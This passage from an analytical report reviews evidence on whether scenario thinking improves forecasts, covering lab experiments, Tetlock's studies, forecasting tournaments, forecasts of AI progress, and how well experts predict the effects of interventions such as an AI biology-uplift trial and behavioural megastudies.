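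The good and bad scenarios did not cancel out, because the students seem to have believed whichever one matched the latest figure, taking a chance rise in sales as the start of the good scenario and a chance fall as the start of the bad one. People who forecast from a graph tend to give too much weight to the last point, and the scenarios made this worse. For the products with steadier sales, students without scenarios forecast about 11 units more for every 10 units by which the last week's sales exceeded the average, while students with scenarios forecast about 15 units more.

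The design put scenarios at a disadvantage, because the stories contained no information about the artificial sales figures and the best response was to ignore them. A real supplier dispute, by contrast, would be a good reason to lower a forecast. The experiment shows that a balanced pair of stories can harm forecasts when it adds no information, and that people do not notice. The students who received scenarios rated them about 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

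Evidence from finance, however, suggests that scenarios can improve forecasts. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, describes research on American share analysts who valued companies under several scenarios instead of giving a single figure. Their forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic. The scenarios may have helped because they included numbers and concerned companies that the analysts followed for a living. But the analysts were not randomly assigned to the method, and those who work out several valuations may be more careful anyway.

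Studies of whole companies have the same weakness. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and made more profit, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may be more likely to adopt it. The data also came from only 22 water companies and 25 computer consultancies, too few for Goodwin and Wright to draw even tentative conclusions.

### Confidence

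Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. In an experiment by Paul Schoemaker (1993), MBA students estimated quantities relevant to an issue they chose, such as a company's profit margin, and gave a range around each estimate. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. But in Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), psychology undergraduates who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group in their forecasts of things like the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades.

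The second result deserves somewhat more weight because Schoemaker had no control group, and his students might have widened their ranges simply because someone asked them again. Phadnis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects. A scenario may give someone who understands a business a reason to doubt her forecast, while someone who knows little about murder rates may have nothing else to base a forecast on.

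Wider ranges would probably be an improvement, because the true value often falls outside the ranges people give. Goodwin and colleagues tested directly whether the students underestimated how much sales varied. They asked the students how likely sales were to fall within 5% of their forecast, and worked out the variation each answer implied. It was too low in 402 of 408 cases, and the scenarios made no reliable difference.

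The best evidence on experienced people comes from Phadnis and colleagues, who ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that intended to use the participants' advice. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. In one workshop, at an ocean port, they judged whether the port should make each of 15 investments over the next 30 years, and said how sure they were. They did this before seeing any scenario, after spending a morning on one, and again after hearing about all of them.

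By the end of the day, 69.5% of the judgments had changed, but average confidence had only gone from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty, because some people had become surer and others less sure, in about equal measure. In a similar workshop at a state transport department, 55% of judgments changed, again with no clear shift in overall confidence. The workshops had no control group, so some of the changes may be due to people's ordinary inconsistency when they answer the same question twice.

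### Willingness to change a plan

The morning session shows how a single scenario affects experts' judgments. The researchers had assigned each expert to a scenario at random, within groups of similar people. Among the port experts' changed judgments, 63% of those about investments that suited the scenario became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. Of the changed judgments about investments that the scenario made wasteful, 69% became less favourable. This is partly circular, because the same experts had voted on which investments suited their scenario. Still, the result resembles those of the experiments on imagined elections and football games, because experts' opinions of real investments depended partly on which scenario they were assigned.

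People who were already certain changed their judgments least often, revising 37% of them after the single scenario, compared with 71% of all judgments. This is discouraging for an organisation that hopes scenarios will make its most confident managers doubt their judgments, although someone at the top of the scale can only stay there or become less sure.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings, 27 experts chose among four strategies. These ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside and deciding later, the most flexible. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterward. The questionnaire included a note on how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted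 to the experts what the organisers hoped to see.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* found a similar effect in an experiment with a comparison group. Participants recommended a way of managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Those who saw scenarios were more likely to choose strategies that did well across the whole range of possibilities, largely because they focused more on the worst cases. Whether that is a better choice depends on how likely the worst cases are. If they are very unlikely, the scenarios may have led people to give up too much to guard against them.

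Scenarios may also make people's choices depend less on how the options are worded. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that using scenarios reduced this effect, known as framing bias. Their student participants also rated their decisions more highly, but the business students in Turkey liked their scenarios too, even though they forecast worse with them.

A scenario exercise may change nothing in practice. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of 24 large Australian companies that published climate change scenarios. Many treated the work as a formality, and only some could name an investment or business model that had changed as a result.

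### Tetlock's experts and the futures of Canada

The most cited test of how scenarios affect experts' probabilities is in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock's report on nearly 20 years of political and economic forecasts. His experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance. The best predictor of their accuracy was how they thought. The more open-minded experts, who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, forecast better than those who applied one big theory to everything. Tetlock called the first group foxes and the second hedgehogs.

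Scenario exercises are meant to open people's minds, so they should have helped the hedgehogs. Tetlock had experts explore possible futures for Japan's economy and for Canada, where the province of Quebec was considering independence. In the Canadian exercise, as Collins describes it in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts first answered whether the country would break up. They then gave probabilities to many specific futures, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bad feeling between the two sides. Some stories went further, including one that Econlib (2006) quotes from Tetlock's book, in which Quebec leaves, the Atlantic provinces cling to Ontario and Alberta flirts with the United States.

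The experts' probabilities for the simple question added up to 100%, as they should, but their probabilities for the detailed futures added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, that the inflation was worse for people judging their own field than for outsiders, and for futures that involved change than for those in which things stayed the same. The foxes' usual strength worked against them here, because they could see the merit of each story as they came to it, while the hedgehogs dismissed the stories that did not fit their theory.

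Tetlock had the experts scale their numbers down until they added up to 100%, but this did not return the foxes to their original estimates. For example, a fox might first give Canada a 25% chance of breaking up. After the exercise, her break-up stories add up to 100% and her stories of a surviving Canada to 109%. Scaling both down gives a 48% chance of a break-up, nearly twice her first estimate. Her opinion has moved because of how many stories she considered and how vivid they were. Hedgehogs tended to go back to their original figures.

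Canada stayed together, so the experts who had raised their estimates of a break-up scored worse. Collins reports that the exercise reduced the foxes' accuracy to the level of the hedgehogs. LeCompte rightly calls the evidence for lost accuracy limited. It comes from the futures of only two countries, and one of them came close to breaking up in 1995, when Quebec's voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. An expert who gave a break-up a fairly high probability may have been closer to the truth than her score suggests. The inflated totals are much firmer evidence, because probabilities that add up to 209% are wrong whatever happened in Canada.

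Tetlock's experts were doing something much closer to scenario enumeration than to scenario planning, which uses four futures rather than dozens and asks for no probabilities. This makes the result more relevant to estimates of AI risk. The foxes' overall estimates also moved enough that they lost their lead, whereas the search planners' overall estimate hardly moved. The effect is probably avoidable, since scenario training that warned forecasters about probabilities totaling more than 100% was associated with better accuracy in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project.

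Exercises about the past had one clear benefit. Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and LeCompte reports that a scenario exercise partly corrected these memories. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%, and the foxes again did worst.

### Scoring scenarios against later events

A set of four futures is hard to score even decades later. The planners gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. They also deliberately chose the corners of the grid, so the real outcome will most likely fall between them and match none of the stories. Each story contains so many details that some will almost certainly be wrong.

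The claim that a set of scenarios bounds what could happen is easier to test. Goodwin and Wright write that a conventional set for the British economy might run from a 2% fall in output to 5% growth. In 2020 output fell by about 10%. But one miss does not show that planners' ranges are generally too narrow, and a planner could avoid all misses by making her ranges extremely wide. To make the claim testable, she would have to say how often she expects the outcome to fall inside them. If she thinks each of her two ranges has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the two are independent, the outcome should fall inside both 81% of the time.

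Without such figures, the record consists mostly of anecdotes. One of the two authors ran a scenario exercise for the mortgage business of a large European bank a few months before the American subprime crisis. The directors chose interest-only mortgages and the health of the broker trade as their two main uncertainties. None of them noticed the signs of the coming crash, and the bank was considering lending more to subprime borrowers.

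NASA's Johnson Space Center had the opposite experience. A team there began work in 2005 on three scenarios, one of which had the centre working with commercial and international partners. According to Chermack and colleagues, the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and rejected the scenarios in 2006. A private company has been flying NASA's astronauts to the space station since 2020. Both stories are memorable because of how they ended, so they provide little evidence of how often scenarios include the developments that turn out to matter.

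*Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) reports how many predictions in imagined scenarios came true. In December 2015, the researchers asked 40 students in Turkey to imagine that the government had banned Syrian refugees from entering the country, and to write down what might follow within six months. Turkey took such a decision a few weeks later. Each student's first scenario contained between zero and 17 predictions, and the researchers checked these against reliable news sources. On average, they found evidence that 45% of the predictions had come true.

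That figure is hard to interpret, because there was no comparison group and the students gave no probabilities. Some predictions were also too vague to be proved wrong, such as that the ban "might affect unemployment rate", while others may have come true without being reported in the news. The task was unusually close to estimating what a safety measure would achieve, since the students had to imagine a policy and work out its consequences. But Wicke and colleagues could only check whether the predicted events had happened. Some of them might have happened without the ban, and a student who predicted those would have correctly forecast events in the next six months but wrongly attributed them to the policy.

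## What do forecasting tournaments show about scenario thinking?

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers score every answer once the outcome is known. They can therefore test scenario thinking in a way that isn't possible in a planning workshop, by teaching one group to use scenarios but not another and comparing the groups' scores on dozens of real questions.

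The best-known test began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored five university groups to compete at forecasting world politics. One group, the Good Judgment Project, included Philip Tetlock and produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years.

### Scenario training and probability training

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment the project ran inside the tournament. The project randomly assigned about 1,600 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. It also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams. In the first year they answered 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would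 leave office in Italy before 2012.

In the scenario course, people learned to think up new futures, take more possibilities seriously and draw decision trees. They also learned to avoid predicting too much change, telling self-contradictory stories, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Tetlock's experts had made that last mistake when judging possible futures for Canada.

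People in the probability course learned to check how often an event had happened in similar past cases, to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, and to extend existing trends. The course also warned them against overconfidence and ignoring base rates.

Both courses made forecasts more accurate, and probability training helped more than scenario training. The table gives average Brier scores for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. Its scores for yes-or-no questions are double those described earlier, so someone who always answers 50% gets 0.50.

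| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

In the middle two weeks, scenario training made no difference to people working alone. It helped more in other groups, especially among teams in the first week of a question, where it lowered the score from 0.42 to 0.36 (lower is better). The simple average score across all three periods and all three ways of working was 0.36 with no training, 0.34 with scenario training and 0.31 with probability training.

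The ranking of the two courses is uncertain because probability training's lead depends on who is counted. In a later analysis of the same year, which included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions, scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%. That analysis covered fewer than 400 people, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

The scenario course also combined encouragement to imagine more futures with warnings about the errors this can cause, so the experiment doesn't show that imagining more scenarios helps. The warnings may account for the whole improvement. Testing this would have required a group that learned to list scenarios but heard no warnings. The untrained group took no substitute course, so some of the benefit of both courses could come from feeling better prepared. Mellers and colleagues still found a benefit after allowing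 for how late people forecast and how often they revised, so extra effort of those kinds doesn't explain all of it.

From the second year, the project merged the two courses into one. People who took it scored 12% better than untrained people in the second year, 6% better in the third and 7% better in the fourth. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which of the course's principles they had used to explain a forecast. Those who said they had compared the question with similar past cases were more accurate. Using the course's political principles, which included watching for unlikely "wildcard" events, was not linked to greater accuracy. People chose which principles to use, so better forecasters may simply have been more likely to look for past cases.

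### Starting from a base rate

For the second year, the project named its 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. In the middle two weeks of a question, their average score was 0.19, where lower is better, compared with 0.28 for trained people in ordinary teams and 0.39 for untrained people working alone. If luck had put them at the top in the first year, most should have slipped back towards the average in the second, but they did not.

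Superforecasters' scores cannot show how much of their success came from their way of thinking, because they also had talented teammates and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Their record also comes mostly from questions about whether something will happen, although researchers have since asked them to predict a trial result and to judge AI safeguards.

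The method usually associated with forecasting tournaments is to start from a base rate and then adjust it for what is special about the case. One question from September 2011 was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, because such deaths had occurred in about a fifth of past four-month periods. They then lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without a death. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over four months falls to about 11% after two months and about 4% with 20 days to go.

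A Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death 20 days before the question closed. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. One miss is weak evidence against the method, but it shows how badly a sensible forecaster can score on a single question.

Scenarios still have a use in this method. News that a navy has started to board fishing boats, for example, suggests how the next clash could begin and is a reason to go above 20%. But the base rate comes first and limits how far the story can move the estimate. Scenario enumeration starts with the stories instead. An analyst who imagined five kinds of deadly clash and gave each an 8% chance would arrive at 40%, twice the historical rate, and the procedure includes no check against that rate.

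An analyst of AI catastrophes would have to take her base rate from a broader class, such as new technologies or accidents in dangerous industries. She would have to choose which class to use, and different classes give very different rates.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, but forecasts of catastrophe usually look decades ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a small study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, is one of the few to score forecasts that look so far ahead. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

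The table gives Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, on the scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the score for assigning every case a probability equal to the frequency that was later observed. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance, so this was a hard benchmark to beat.

| Question | Specialists | Generalists | True frequency for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New declared nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
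| Border changes and secessions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average 25-year probability of 72% to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage on borders, but both groups did better than the benchmark.

Knowledge of how events might unfold seems to have helped the proliferation specialists. One specialist explained their 1997 forecasts by saying that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The pattern of forecasts suggests that other specialists reasoned similarly. This was scenario thinking, but about particular countries with known weapons programmes, governments and enemies.

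There is some evidence for long-range skill, but it is limited. The proliferation result depends on three countries, and only 15 of the forecasters were specialists in that subject. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the period turned out to be calm.

The study also tested whether people adjust properly for time. If an event has a probability f in one period and the risk stays constant, its probability over T periods is:

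1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10% chance over five years therefore becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. The forecasters raised their estimates by an average of 4 percentage points between five and ten years and another 8 between ten and 25. But most of those who started at 10% or more gave lower long-term estimates than the formula implies, though proliferation specialists came closest to it. An analyst who judges each pathway over the next 25 years is likely to make the same mistake, which would make her total too low even if splitting the event into pathways pushes it up.

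### Forecasts of AI progress

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

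| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts seem to have expected more change in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The typical superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the typical expert $3.50.

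Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, which suited the formulas. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula.

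Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI systems reached 94% by September.

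The misses in mathematics were even larger. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. That summer, leading forecasters had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem in 2026 at only 5% (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

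Todd partly blames the choice of trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters who were unsure whether this would last settled on a rate between the old and new ones. He also thinks he misread the early part of the curve. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same trend takes it to 8% and then 16%, but people can easily expect 6% and then 8%. Starting from the past worked badly here because the more distant past was no longer a good guide.

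*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed month-by-month scenario of how AI might advance to superintelligence, did better than most of these forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts he looked at. The scenario includes figures and dates, so people could check it.

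The scenario's success does not show that writing a scenario improves a forecast. Its writers already expected very fast progress, so when progress was fast, their story was bound to compare well with predictions of slower progress. People who expected AI to stall could have written an equally detailed story and been badly wrong. A fair test would randomly assign forecasters with similar expectations either to write a scenario before forecasting or to forecast without one.

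Todd's list also makes forecasters look worse than they were, because many of the misses share a cause. When AI improves faster than people expect, their forecasts of test scores and company revenue will both be too low. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. In the survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on four of five AI tests. The median was 20 points too low on the fifth, Cybench, which measures hacking skill. Some respondents had stressed how hard that test seemed instead of extending the trend, much as one would expect from the simulation heuristic.

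AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, though the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems in a tournament that summer, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. AI systems have underestimated AI progress too, as Alexander notes. But they are cheap to run, so a researcher could have them answer thousands of questions with and without a list of scenarios and compare the scores, though the result might not apply to people.

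### Small probabilities of catastrophe

Accurate forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed about long-term risks, so an official cannot simply adopt a shared figure from them. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. Three years of results measure skill only roughly, and more questions will have answers in 2030, but so far a good record does not help to settle who is right about extinction.

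In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group, all of them subject experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If both groups agreed that a measure would remove half the risk, the first would estimate that it lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, and the second by 0.06.

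A good score on a rare catastrophe may also reflect only a low estimate. In 1997, Tetlock's proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Both groups gave about a 40% chance of nuclear weapons being used in the next 100 years.

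Tetlock and colleagues recommend using the logarithmic score for such questions instead. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk. If the catastrophe does not happen, their logarithmic scores are 0.010 and 0.001, a difference too small to show which forecaster to believe.

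## How well do people predict what an intervention will do?

Most tournament questions ask whether something will happen. An official considering a safety rule needs to know how much difference the rule would make, so she has to compare a future with the rule to one without it. A forecaster can predict one of those futures well and still badly misjudge the difference between them.

In an experiment on honesty, researchers gave "lost" wallets containing different amounts of money to strangers around the world and counted how many of the wallets came back. A group of economists predicted the return rates, and *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) compares their predictions with the results.

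| Money in the wallet | Predicted return rate | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate for the $94 wallets exactly. But they expected adding $94 to an empty wallet to lower the return rate by three percentage points, and it raised the rate by 27.

### What accompanies a law and what the law does

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome Y when X is present, written P(Y | X). An interventional forecast gives the probability of Y if someone brings X about, written P(Y | do(X)). The two differ when something that leads to X also affects Y. For example, rain is likely on days when many people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas does not make it rain.

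Safety laws have this problem because governments often pass them after disasters. Imagine 100 countries with chemical plants. Twenty have dangerous old plants and have recently had a disaster. Without a new law, each of these 20 has a 40% chance of a serious accident in the next ten years, and each of the other 80 has a 5% chance. The law halves the risk in any country that passes it. Sixteen of the 20 high-risk countries pass it, but only four of the other 80 do.

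The expected number of accidents in the 20 countries with the law is 16 × 20% + 4 × 2.5% = 3.3, or 16.5% per country. The expected number in the 80 countries without it is 4 × 40% + 76 × 5% = 5.4, or 6.8% per country.

| | Chance of an accident with the law | Chance of an accident without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each country decides for itself | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| All 100 countries do the same | 6% | 12% |

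The first row contains the conditional probabilities and the second contains the interventional ones. Someone who compares the figures in the first row will think the law more than doubles the risk, when the law actually halves it.

The error can also make a measure look more effective than it is. If the most careful AI companies are the first to adopt a safety practice, they will have fewer accidents than their rivals even if the practice does nothing.

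A good forecasting record is little evidence that someone can predict what an intervention will do. Suppose the organisers of a tournament ask, "If this country passes the law, will it have a serious accident?" They can only score the question for countries that pass the law, so the best answer is the accident rate among those countries, 16.5%. A forecaster who gives that answer will be perfectly calibrated, but a government can't learn from it what the law would achieve.

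To estimate what a safety measure achieves, an analyst should picture the same world with and without it. If she instead pictures "a world where the government has passed the rule", she may also imagine a frightening incident that led to the rule, or an unusually competent government, and attribute their effects to the rule.

A randomised trial removes the difference between the two kinds of forecast. When researchers choose at random who gets an intervention, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, so a large difference afterwards is probably due to the intervention. Trials therefore give good estimates of an intervention's true effect, and researchers can score people's predictions against them.

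### A trial of whether AI helps novices

One such trial, relevant to AI risk, tested whether large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) help novices do laboratory work in biology. Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 people to work with the internet alone or with the internet and several models available in mid-2025. It then counted how many completed three main tasks within eight weeks.

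The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions.

| | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
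| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do and expected the models to help considerably. The novices with models did slightly worse than those without, with about four people succeeding compared with five, though the difference was not statistically significant.

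The trial had so few successes that it can't rule out a modest benefit, and a rough calculation suggests the result is compatible with a true improvement of up to six or seven percentage points. The 15-point gap between the overall medians is clearly too large to fit that range, but the superforecasters' gap of eight points is only just outside it.

Superforecasters came closest to the two success rates and virologists were furthest off. The ranking is less clear for predictions of the models' effect. The virologists' medians differed by ten points, only slightly more than the superforecasters' eight. In relative terms, the virologists expected a smaller effect, since their median rose by a third while the superforecasters' doubled. These gaps are only a rough guide, because the difference between two medians may not be the difference a typical forecaster expected. The groups were also small,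 and none of the reported tests found a statistically significant difference between them.

In the median forecasts, models raised novices' success rate from 12% to 27%. If that were right, keeping novices away from models would prevent 56% of their successes, and an analyst relying on those forecasts would have used that figure as the measure's efficacy. The trial found no sign that the measure would prevent any successes.

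Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores, but here they overestimated its usefulness. Even with a model that scores well, the novice must ask the right questions, recognise a bad answer and carry out the work, and forecasters may have given these steps too little thought. The result applies only to models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable.

### From the trial to the risk

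The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Learning that they had been wrong about the models' effect on novices changed their view of the total risk only a little. 26 forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

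Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would believe if a later trial found a larger effect. The median risk estimate rose to 0.7% if 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% without, and to 1.3% if 50% of those with models succeeded. Both figures are roughly what we would expect if a third of the original 0.3% risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed the same. A fivefold increase would then give 5 × 0.1% + 0.2% = 0.7%, and a tenfold increase would give 1.2%.

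Those figures are conditional forecasts, so they don't show that cutting novices' success to a fifth would reduce the risk from 0.7% to 0.3%. A dramatic trial result would be a sign that AI had become more capable in general, which could raise the risk in other ways. Preventing novices from using the models would not remove those other dangers.

### How large people expect effects to be

Social scientists have collected many more predictions of this kind, mostly about attempts to change people's behaviour. Some of the best-known come from a megastudy, a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once on the same outcome (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*).

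In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Thirty scientists designed the programmes, which gave the 61,293 participants various combinations of messages and small rewards. Forty-five percent of the programmes increased weekly gym visits by a statistically significant amount, between 9% and 27%. Only 8% of them had a measurable effect after the four weeks.

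The researchers had also asked professors of public health, behavioural science practitioners and members of the public to predict the programmes' effects. According to Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022), the predictions were "9.1 times too optimistic" on average. People in the comparison group went to the gym about 1.5 times a week, and the best programme added 0.4 visits.

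An error of that size is not typical. In a later megastudy, nearly 700,000 pharmacy customers received either one of 22 reminders to get a flu vaccination or no reminder. *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) reports that members of the public predicted the average increase in vaccinations about correctly, while the scientists who designed the messages underestimated it by around 25%. It also cites a study by DellaVigna and Linos in which academics overestimated the effects of government trials but practitioners did not.

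Another exception is *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), in which experts forecast how well 15 ways of motivating people to work harder at a task would do, some using pay and others psychology. The experts' average forecast closely matched the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. According to Collins, experts were about right on psychological nudges but underestimated the effect of pay.

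Famous results can be unusual, so a collection that nobody chose for its results is a better guide. The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers post studies in progress and other people forecast the findings. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024, with 53,298 forecasts. More than 4,700 people took part, according to the platform. In the 66 projects that had results, people overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good predictor of the actual effect.

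*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reports five studies with 640 professional behavioural scientists. Their predictions were no better, and often worse, than those of simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect".

Forecasts can be informative and still have larger errors than predicting zero for everything. Suppose three measures have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a forecaster predicts 5, 10 and 15. She has ranked them perfectly, but her average error is 8 points. Someone who predicts zero for all three has an average error of only 2 points but can't tell which measure is best. Dividing the forecaster's numbers by five would make them exactly right. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend a correction of this kind, called shrinking, to make forecasts more realistic. Choosing how much to shrink requires past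 results, and there are none for measures against a catastrophe.

Part of the optimism may come from what forecasters have read. Researchers often don't publish studies that found no effect, so someone who knows the published literature has mostly seen interventions that worked. Duckworth and Milkman point out that a megastudy makes it easy to report the failures alongside the successes. The experiments on imagined outcomes suggest that picturing a measure working may also make people too confident in it, but the forecasting studies did not test that explanation.

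### Choosing the better intervention

A government with a fixed budget may only need to know which of two measures works better. It can then use forecasts that exaggerate both effects, as long as they exaggerate them about equally.

The forecasts in the gym study also failed this test, because they did not correlate reliably with the programmes' actual effects. Collins argues that the test was too weak to show much. Each judge rated only three programmes, and each programme had just 17 forecasts from the public, nine from professors and five from practitioners. The programmes' true order was also unclear, so even a perfect forecaster would have had trouble showing skill. Only 13 programmes differed significantly from any other, and even the best could not be distinguished statistically from more than half of the others.

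The flu study was a fairer test because it had far more patients and its forecasters judged all 22 messages. The public's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The predictions of the scientists who designed the messages had no correlation with the results. Neither group picked the most effective message, which told patients that a vaccine was waiting for them.

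The most encouraging results come from combining forecasts. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, used 863 experts' predictions of the results of seven large trials, which included cash payments in Kenya, wage subsidies in Jordan and vaccination in Sweden. He checked how often forecasters correctly predicted which policy had the larger effect in 161 pairs of policies within the trials.

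| Who forecast | Correct, all pairs | Correct, pairs with clearly different effects |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 65% | |
| Average of 10 experts | 82% | 88% |
| Average of 30 experts | 86% | 92% |

In the Swedish trial, a payment of about $24 raised vaccination by just over four percentage points, while information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7 points. Individual experts correctly predicted that the payment would work better only 55% of the time, barely above chance, while groups of ten did so 95% of the time.

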